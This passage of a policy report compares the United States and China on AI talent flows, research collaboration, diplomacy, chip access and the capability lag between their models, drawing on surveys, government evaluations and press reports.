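The American net gain fell by about nine tenths, but the chart cannot show whether fewer people arrived, more people left, or both. A drop this large is possible even with no change in arrivals. If 1,000 people arrive, the net gain is 325 when 675 leave and 26 when 974 leave. The gain is also tiny beside the existing workforce, which includes 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the same data. The values are twelve-month rolling averages, apparently of monthly moves, which would make 26.0 about 300 people a year.

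The data have a worse defect for comparisons with China, which is that they come from Zeki, a company that identifies talent outside China through research, data repositories and new models. They may be useful for tracking movement between the United States and countries such as India and Canada, which had negative net flows of 16.9 and 7.1 in 2025, but they are a poor guide to movement between the United States and China. The highlighted finding that the United States has more AI talent than any other country also rests on data with no Chinese total.

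Counts of the whole AI workforce vary widely. Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. Zeki's American total is nearly sixteen times as large, presumably because it includes many people who build models and datasets but seldom publish research. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (Zhang, 2025) describes a separate report on research trends with a similar Chinese total of 52,000 in 2024, up from fewer than 10,000 in 2015. Totals for the two countries are worth comparing only when they use the same definition, as Digital Science's do.

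### Researchers in the rest of the world

Outside the two leaders, a country's position depends heavily on keeping the people it educates. The Carnegie Endowment puts retention at 89% in the United States, 77% in South Korea and 60% in Europe. By contrast, only 10% of the 411 researchers in the sample with Indian first degrees work in India, according to Hindustan Times. India's share of all the researchers fell from 6.2% to 4%, although the number of Indian-educated researchers almost certainly grew with the conference.

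Asian countries other than China have mostly gained. KAIST rose twelve places in Carnegie's ranking of institutions, and Singapore's two main universities entered the top twenty. In Zeki's data, Singapore has about 110 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people, compared with 65 in the United States. Only Switzerland has more, by a small margin. ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of Carnegie's ranking, even though Europe as a whole became slightly more attractive as a place to work.

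These gains have not made leading researchers much less concentrated in a few countries. China and the United States together employed about 74% of Carnegie's researchers in 2022 and 75% in 2025, and the effective number of countries was at most about 3.5 in both years. In MacroPolo's 2019 sample, the United States employed 59% and China 11%, and the effective number was at most about 2.8. The talent data give the distribution argument some support, since the United States has lost the dominance it had in 2019, but the shift has mainly been toward China.

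Within countries, AI talent can also concentrate in a few firms. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used about 535 million employment records to trace moves from AI jobs to other companies within the same market, in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The top 10% of hiring firms received 73.0% of these moves in 2022, up from 55.8% in 2010. The share for workers leaving other kinds of jobs stayed near 83%, so AI hiring moved closer to the already high concentration of other hiring.

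The leading firms changed more often in AI, however. Li and colleagues defined the core as the best-connected tenth of firms. In the United States, an average of 72.6% of the AI core stayed in it from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% of the core in the network for other jobs. Their data exclude China and end in 2022, before the recent competition for AI researchers, but at least until then, a company that attracted much of the talent could not count on keeping its position.

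### Pay, computing power and the freedom to move

The Carnegie Endowment offers two likely reasons more Chinese researchers stay in China. Graduates can find jobs more easily in the country's booming AI industry, and tighter visa rules make it harder to move to the United States. Data on where people ended up cannot show how much each reason contributed.

Chinese employers have become more attractive to AI researchers. Kevin Xu, founder of the investment firm Interconnected Capital, thinks a job at DeepSeek can now bring as much prestige as one at OpenAI, whereas five years ago the usual choice was between companies such as Google and Tencent. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc khó thu hút nhân tài AI nước ngoài* reports his view from a *New York Times* article. Nikkei Asia found ByteDance, Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou recruiting at NeurIPS in San Diego, partly to hire Chinese graduates of American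 universities. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering ByteDance told Nikkei that frontier work was possible in China too. Yao Shunyu, a leading researcher at OpenAI, had already moved to Tencent as its chief AI scientist.

Sources disagree about how pay in China compares with pay in the United States. Ma said in an interview that pay in China had come fairly close to Silicon Valley levels, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), while Qian puts pay at Chinese laboratories at roughly one eighth of that at American ones. They may be describing different people, since a company can match American offers for a few top researchers and pay everyone else much less. Stan reports that Chinese AI and chip companies are giving engineers shares to keep them, which could narrow the gap. On present evidence, pay is a weak explanation for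 why the typical researcher would choose China.

American employers also benefit from having more computing power. Qian argues that chip shortages leave researchers at Chinese companies less free to test new ideas, which makes it hard to hire people back from the United States. Leading Chinese laboratories are also small. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about one twentieth as many employees as Anthropic. Qian concludes that movement of researchers would not change the frontier much during any deliberate US slowdown in AI development. That is plausible over a year or two, but it does not address Sheehan and Zhuang's longer-term worry that the United States will lose its main foreign source of researchers.

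American policy has made moving to the United States harder. A 2020 presidential proclamation bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion", the policy of sharing technology between civilian and military bodies. The Trump administration has since revoked the visas of some students with ties to the Chinese government and proposed a fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners. Sheehan and Zhuang also cite long visa delays, searches of electronic devices at the border and a series of prosecutions, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

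Officials defend some of these limits as protection against technology theft. Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that nobody knows how many researchers engage in economic espionage, but that losses from theft could hardly match the contribution of people who do a quarter to a third of American AI research. In the *Washington Post*, Ma urged the United States to withdraw the 2020 proclamation.

The newest measures have probably not had time to show up in the data. The Carnegie study does not date researchers' moves, and Yingyi Ma, a sociologist at Syracuse University, told the *New York Times* that most of the people it covers decided to study or work in the United States years ago. The 87% retention figure is therefore a limited guide to the choices researchers are making now. Ma expects any loss of appeal to build up slowly over decades, by which time it would be difficult to reverse.

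China has begun to stop some people from leaving. InfoCom reports rules that let the authorities bar Chinese citizens from going abroad for months or years if they break export controls in ways that threaten the country's industrial or technological security. In 2026 officials restricted the travel of the two founders of Manus, an AI start-up that Meta had planned to buy for $2 billion. According to Báo Mới, they later tightened travel restrictions on some other AI entrepreneurs and researchers, and on their spouses and children. Retention in China is therefore partly forced, but its rise from 57% to 69% began well before these restrictions, which probably contributed little to it.

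According to the distribution argument, losing researchers to other countries restrains leaders. This works only if researchers can leave and another country will admit them. Chinese exit bans restrict travel by the researchers whose departure would hurt the state most, and American visa rules make it harder for researchers to move to the United States.

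## How much do researchers and governments still cooperate across borders?

Researchers who cannot move abroad can still exchange ideas with those in other countries by writing papers together, citing each other's work and presenting at the same conferences. The distribution argument depends on this exchange to spread discoveries quickly from one country to others. Researchers in the United States and China write more AI papers together than those in any other pair of countries, but fewer than expected given the two countries' total output. Governments have announced several kinds of cooperation since July 2026, but these have so far led to little beyond talks and a promise of training places.

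### Joint papers and why raw counts mislead

Researchers in the US and China wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, according to Georgetown University data reported in The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). Britain and Australia were a distant second and third among China's partners.

Raw counts mislead, however, because countries that publish a lot share many papers with nearly everyone. France, for example, matters much more to Tunisian AI research than to Italian. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, 2026) report that in 2021 Italy wrote 198 AI papers with France, about 5% of its 3,630 international collaborations. Tunisia wrote only 52 with France, but they were almost 15% of its 352 international collaborations.

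To correct for size, the researchers compared the real numbers with what chance would produce. They took 1,992,760 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 from OpenAlex, along with about 1.2 million other papers that cite them, and left out papers without a known country. For each year, they built one network of joint papers between countries and another of citations, then generated 500 random versions. In these, each country keeps roughly the same number of partner countries and the same number of joint papers, but those papers are shared with different partners.

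The z-score is the number of joint papers in the real network minus the number expected from the random networks, divided by the standard deviation. For example, if two countries would write 100 joint papers by chance, with a standard deviation of 20, and they write 150, the z-score is 2.5. Gallo and colleagues call a tie significant if its z-score averaged more than 2 from 2017 to 2021.

By this measure, the United States and China moved apart between 2000 and 2021. They have shared more papers and more citations than any other pair of countries since 2008, and both numbers grew steadily, but they fell further behind the expected numbers, which grew faster.

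Gallo and colleagues infer that the United States and China are holding back from working together, but another explanation also fits the data. The expected number of joint papers depends on how much each country collaborates with the whole world, so it rises when Chinese researchers write more papers with colleagues in Pakistan, even if their work with Americans continues as before. The best-known American restrictions cannot have started the trend, because it began well before the China Initiative of 2018 to 2022, under which the US government investigated Chinese researchers working in the country.

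### Which countries moved towards the United States or China

The United States and China have similar numbers of international papers but very different partners. The United States had significant ties with 46 countries across South America, Europe, Africa and Asia. China had such ties with only 17, mostly neighbours or places with old connections to it, such as Pakistan, Vietnam and Hong Kong. The tie between the two countries was not significant.

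China's ties are growing quickly, though. Gallo and colleagues also tracked whether the 30 most productive countries moved closer to or further from the United States and China between 2000 and 2021, based on joint papers and citations combined.

| Movement, 2000 to 2021 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Towards the United States, away from China | Britain, Germany |
| Towards both | France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
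| Towards China, no clear movement relative to the United States | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain and others |
| Towards China, away from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |

The table shows which way countries moved, not how close they were. India, for example, moved sharply away from the United States but still had a significant tie with it at the end of the period. Some groupings also depend on the method. In a second version of the analysis, Australia moved towards both countries, and Russia moved away from the United States.

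The countries that moved towards both the United States and China matter most for the distribution argument. If American and Chinese researchers stopped working together, French or Japanese researchers could still learn from both and pass on what they learned. Gallo and colleagues think the European Union is well placed to do this. But they also found that its most productive members collaborate significantly with smaller neighbours and not with each other, so Europe may connect the two countries through several separate groups rather than as a single one.

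The data on AI papers end in 2021, before the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022 and before the boom in large language models. The results are therefore better evidence of a long trend than of today's relations.

### Joint papers at NeurIPS

WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think* gives a more recent count. Of the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025, 141 (2.7%) had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0%) a year earlier. The drop in share is small enough to be chance. The number of joint papers held steady through a year of political tension but did not keep up with the conference, which grew by 18%.

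Whether 3% is a lot depends on the comparison. Most research teams work within one country, so the share would be low even between friendly countries. The count also misses personal links. If Chinese-educated researchers at American institutions write a paper with American colleagues, it counts as purely American.

*China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024), a study of 350,000 AI scientists and 5 million papers, found that the two countries' joint work has more impact than the work either does without the other. Researchers with partners abroad may be stronger to begin with, which would explain part of the difference. If the rest comes from the collaboration itself, both countries lose good research by working together less than they could.

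### The dispute over sanctions at NeurIPS

In March 2026 a rule change briefly threatened this exchange. The San Diego-based foundation that runs NeurIPS announced that it would not review or publish papers from institutions under US sanctions and trade restrictions, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reported that the rule would have excluded companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

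Chinese scientists objected within days. Senior researchers resigned, and the China Computer Federation urged its members to cut ties with the conference unless the rule changed, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", according to Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026). The association said it would stop paying for travel to the conference and stop counting papers from NeurIPS 2026, according to WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*. At least six scholars turned down posts as area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of papers.

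The organisers reversed course after four days. NeurIPS (2026) said its handbook had linked to a US government tool covering far more restrictions than the conference has to follow, and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. It apologised and corrected the link. The conference now welcomes submissions from "all compliant institutions and individuals", so some legal limits remain. NeurIPS says ACM and IEEE, two large professional societies in computing and engineering, apply the same limits to their own conferences.

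In April, after the reversal, The Wire China found that Chinese bodies had withdrawn funding and that researchers were still dealing with the consequences. Chinese institutions still take part in the conference, however, and its 2026 organisers include a tutorial chair from Peking University and a track chair from Ant Group, the Chinese financial-technology company.

The main NeurIPS 2026 conference opens in Sydney on 6 December, with smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris. If Chinese researchers sent their best papers elsewhere this year, counts based on the conference will understate China's research for reasons unrelated to its quality.

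The dispute also showed a limit to the openness of research. Anyone can read the papers, but the foundation that decides who may present them has to obey American law. China can respond by withdrawing money and recognition, which would split the field further.

### China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile been building its own international body. It proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Gokce (2026), in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*. The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that promises to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding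 nations* (2026) notes that WAICO is outside the United Nations system.

Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and ten African countries among the founders. The United States did not join, nor did any other G7 member or any EU country. India, South Korea and Singapore did not join either, although their AI research had been moving towards China's. Countries that do more research with China have not necessarily accepted its leadership in AI diplomacy.

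Opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai the next day, Xi said AI development should be like a symphony of international cooperation, not one country's solo, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He also criticised countries that stretch the meaning of national security in AI or put their own security above that of others, presumably a reference to American export controls. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the same audience that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

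Xi's most concrete offer was 5,000 places over five years on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries. Divided evenly among WAICO's other 28 founders, that would be about 36 places a year each, and other developing countries can presumably apply too. He also promised to work with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

Training could help a country with few AI specialists, but it does little about the foreign dependence that worries Okolo and Raji. Trained specialists still need models and chips, and neither InfoCom nor Xinhua reported any pledge of chips, computing time or money. The founding agreement's aims are general, such as keeping AI safe, fair and beneficial. WAICO gives its members a place to discuss AI and perhaps to agree on standards, but so far it has not given them a share in China's own capacity.

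### The US-China dialogue

In September 2026 Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led a dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks, the first under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two countries announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua still used "artificial intelligence".

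In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing testing methods could benefit both countries without helping either build stronger models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

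That understanding would matter if it held, but it does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They also have not said which military decisions it covers or how involved a human must be, so a commander who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds might satisfy it.

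The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN). The talks will probably stay narrow. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI, which suggests that he would accept warnings and information sharing but not joint limits.

### Chips as the test of cooperation

Chips are much harder to share than papers or warnings, and the United States is restricting them further. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Shipping these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil now requires a licence unless the company is headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at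 APEC*. The rule took effect on the day the presidents met, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil are founders of WAICO, China's organisation. They can join it freely, but the rule makes it harder for their own companies to build data centres with the best American chips, and easier for American companies to do so there. If that leaves them renting computing capacity from American firms, the United States will have more influence over their use of AI than WAICO does.

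## Does China's research strength produce models as good as America's?

American limits on chips matter because researchers need computing power to turn good ideas into good models. China publishes more AI papers than the United States and employs about as many leading researchers, yet Stanford HAI counts 50 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025 and 30 from Chinese ones. South Korea produced five, and Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong one each. These totals are rough because they come from a list that the research group Epoch AI picks by hand. Epoch also found that every frontier model between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States.

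Most estimates put Chinese models only four to eight months behind American ones. The best Chinese models are nearly as good at everyday tasks but clearly worse at the hardest ones.

### Estimates of the lag

Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and reports that the leading models have gained about 14 points a year on it since September 2024. The US government also tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) evaluated V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model released in June by Z.ai, a Beijing company founded by Tsinghua researchers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists more recent findings.

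| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models behind American ones | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open models behind closed ones | From January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro behind American models | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 behind American models | June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber tasks |
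| Epoch AI | Open models behind closed ones, visual reasoning | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open models behind closed ones, cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months for cyber tasks is in the same range. Comparing open with closed models only approximates a comparison of China with the United States. The strongest open models have lately been Chinese, but some Chinese companies also sell closed models.

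The estimated lag depends as much on the method as on the choice of models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that companies release models only every few weeks or months, so a follower's score rarely matches a leader's exactly. Counting from the next stronger frontier model makes the lag look short, while counting from the next weaker one makes it look long. Analysts can also fit smooth trend lines to both countries' models, as scaling01 recommends and CAISI does.

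Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 more than eight months earlier. Kimi K2.6 was therefore either five months or more than eight months behind, depending on which American model it is compared with.

Estimates also differ for GLM-5.2. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. CAISI's comparison put the gap at about six months. Z.ai, the model's developer, placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Claude Opus 4.8.

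### Why user votes and public tests understate the gap

The smallest widely cited gap between American and Chinese models is 2.7%, which Stanford HAI reported for March 2026. It comes from Arena, a website where users ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. At a rating of around 1,500, 2.7% is about 40 points, so users would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

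The percentage means little because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap from 2.7% to 1.6% without changing any votes.

Votes are also a poor measure of performance on hard tasks. Most people ask questions that any strong model answers well, and few can check a difficult proof or a long program. A clear, friendly answer may win even if it contains a subtle mistake. Because voters judge short exchanges, their votes don't measure whether a model can work on a project for hours.

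A related problem with tests that have fixed answers is that questions both models can answer don't reveal any difference between them. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gave Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. The figure comes from LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. With scores that high, both models must be able to answer many of the same questions.

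CAISI's method can be used to calculate how much an easy test understates the gap between two models. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a given difference in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. CAISI converts abilities to a scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's estimated odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's.

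If DeepSeek solves a kind of task 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99.8% of the time, a difference hardly anyone would notice. But GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on tasks that DeepSeek solves half the time, and 61% of the time on tasks that DeepSeek solves 10% of the time.

The actual results are less regular but show the same pattern. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both scored 96% on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44%.

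PortBench also avoids contamination, which happens when a model has seen a test's questions in its training data. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was only about two months behind American models. CAISI, which chose its tests before seeing the results, found a gap of eight months. Z.ai called GLM-5.2 the strongest open model on standard coding tests, but it scored 42% on PortBench, no better than DeepSeek had done two months earlier.

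CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the answer, but others have reached similar conclusions. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also points out that private tests might overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and some hosts may run the models badly. CAISI avoided that problem by downloading the weights and running the models itself.

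Artificial Analysis then changed its ranking. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese report, says the version published on 28 October gives 60% of its weight to questions that are private or have hidden answers. The gap between the best open model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point gap understates how far open models trailed, because it counts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet public. The best models that anyone could download scored 32, compared with 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro led every other model on one of the nine tests, which involves working at a computer's command line.

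### What the cyber tests found

In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that seemed to rival the best American systems at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). British and American government testers then jointly assessed its hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Hacking tests are good at separating strong models because they have many levels of difficulty.

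One test simulated an attack on a company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven. In a test of attacks on the software inside the Chrome browser, the best American models gained full control in about 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

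A test the Israeli company A Security published in November seems to contradict this. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the weaknesses the company had planted in web applications, more than any of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The DeepSeek model cost $0.81 per confirmed finding, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models.

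A Security's tasks were narrower, though. It gave every model the same 100 leads to follow, and it tested no Anthropic model. The government testers had also switched off the American companies' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. Closed models may have refused some of A Security's tasks, so customers could get more hacking help from a weaker open model than from a stronger closed one.

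### Who has the chips

The United States has far more AI compute than China, but recent national figures are scarce. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset of large AI systems and China had 15%. These shares are approximate, because the dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world total and Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries. Stanford HAI found that world capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so the shares are also dated.

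Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity equals that of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Nvidia accounts for more than 60% of it and Google and Amazon for much of the rest, while the Chinese company Huawei has a small but growing share. Much of China's capacity therefore probably still runs on American-designed chips. The United States also has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, but that number is a poor guide to AI capacity because it doesn't reflect what is in them.

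American companies design most of these chips, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip. TSMC began expanding production in the United States in 2025, but a blockade of Taiwan or a major earthquake there would still cut off most new supplies. The American lead in compute therefore depends on factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory.

US-led controls restrict China's access to the most advanced chips and the machines that make them (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). The controls on machines hold back Chinese chipmakers as well as chip buyers. Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in other Asian countries until the United States tightened its rules in November.

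Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published on 27 November, describes the early effects, citing a Reuters report that Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. The latest rule was less than two weeks old at the time. It could already have interrupted rental contracts, but any effect on finished models would take longer to appear.

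DeepSeek is trying to replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's Ascend chips. This also requires moving its programs from CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers use, to Huawei's equivalent, CANN. The switch takes engineering time, but it would make DeepSeek less vulnerable to new American restrictions.

### Why more researchers do not make up for missing chips

To test a new training method, researchers usually train one small model with it and one without, repeat both runs to rule out luck, and then try larger models, since a method that helps a small model may fail on a large one. Each step takes chips, so a shortage of them slows research.

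To illustrate how researchers trade off against chips, suppose that research output is proportional to the square root of the product of the number of researchers and the number of chips. A country with twice as many researchers as its rival and one fifth of the chips would produce about 63% as much research, and it would need five times as many researchers as its rival to match it. Nobody knows the true relationship. Talent matters more than this formula suggests if skilled researchers can learn as much from experiments that use fewer chips, and less if experiments are the main bottleneck.

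China's shortage of advanced chips and memory also limits its other supposed advantages. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* considers electricity and data. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, though industry uses almost two thirds of it. Cheap power helps companies run less efficient chips, but it can't make up for the shortage.

China has little advantage in data either. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so laboratories in both countries train on much the same internet text. Much of the progress now comes from post-training, the stage after pre-training. Post-training needs specialised data, and China's industry for producing such data is much younger than America's. Qian cites an estimate that post-training used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would use 55% by late 2026.

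### How followers stay close with less compute

Chinese models are closer to America's than they would be if chips alone decided quality. Followers save compute partly because they can avoid the leaders' failed experiments. They learn some methods from published papers and others from new employees. Even when a company publishes nothing, its rivals can see from a successful product that an approach works, so they can concentrate their few experiments on it.

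Chinese laboratories have also become efficient. Epoch AI's estimates show that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls quickly. Grok 3, which the American company xAI announced in February 2025, took about 3.5 × 10^26 calculations to train and scored 138.7 on Epoch's index. Nine months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 with about 4.2 × 10^24, roughly one eightieth as many. This comparison somewhat overstates Moonshot's efficiency, because xAI used an unusually large amount of compute. American companies can be efficient too. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 139.6 with about 4.9 × 10^24 calculations.

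One common way to save compute is a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each fragment of text. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time, so it needs less than a tenth of the calculations the full network would need. Buyers benefit from such savings by varying amounts. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, with costs from 53% lower to 41% higher.

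The most disputed method is distillation. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and any reasoning the model displays, and trains its own model to imitate them. This saves much of the work of writing examples and searching for good solutions. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones, and the dispute is over doing it to a competitor's model on a large scale without permission.

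On 8 September the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese AI developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted distillation activities", according to The Korea Times. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories reject the claim that distillation explains their progress. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because answers from American models are all over the internet, so a model trained on web text learns from some of them even if its developer never meant to copy anyone.

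Distillation also works better for some abilities than for others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. A plausible reason is that American companies' safeguards block many dangerous requests, which would leave fewer good answers to copy. Distillation also requires access to a stronger model, so it would become much less useful if American companies kept their best models private or hid the reasoning behind the answers. Some have begun to do so, and Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October.

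### Will the gap close or widen?

The argument that the gap is closing rests on the trend in test scores. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 10% to 15% over the year before June 2026 and 6% in June. By October the gap was 3%. Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea argues that Moonshot's success after Z.ai's shows the progress was not a one-off. He also credits growing expertise and skill at adapting models to Chinese chips, and doubts that export controls can preserve the American lead.

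Opponents of this view can point to the private tests and to how quickly Chinese models lose high rankings. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July, but it fell to ninth by September as American companies released newer models. On the company's revised index, the gap between the leader and Kimi K3.1 Pro grew from 12 points in late October to 18 a month later, mainly because Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. According to Tom's Hardware, the lag could reach nine months if the defences against distillation hold.

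Compute could widen the gap further. The world's computing capacity now doubles about every seven months. If American capacity kept growing at that rate while China's doubled each year, China would go from one fifth of America's capacity to about one eighth in a year. Efficiency gains wouldn't necessarily close the gap, since American laboratories can adopt the same methods and run them on more chips.

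Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lagged American ones by 4 to 14 months between 2023 and 2025, and nearly all the estimates for 2026 fall within that range. The lag has persisted as China's research workforce has grown, and chip controls have not visibly lengthened it. Keeping the lag steady is an achievement, because Chinese models had to improve as fast as American ones with much less compute.

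Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the gap between American and Chinese models has widened somewhat, at least on hard tasks, but it covers only a few weeks and the tests changed. The next large Chinese models will be more informative because their developers will have had less access to rented Nvidia chips and to the reasoning of American models. Any model that DeepSeek trains on Huawei chips will be especially informative.

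## How few companies control advanced AI?

Even if Chinese models stay within a few months of American ones, only a handful of companies in each country may be able to build the most advanced models. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford HAI counts for 2025, and another five jointly with universities. OpenAI released 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic 7 and xAI 5.

### From 2.3 countries to 10 developers

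The effective number reduces such a list to a single figure, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. Of the 89 models on Stanford HAI's chart of countries, 56% are American and 34% Chinese. The squares of those shares are about 0.32 and 0.11, and the other five countries together add less than 0.01. The sum is 0.43, so the effective number is 2.3.

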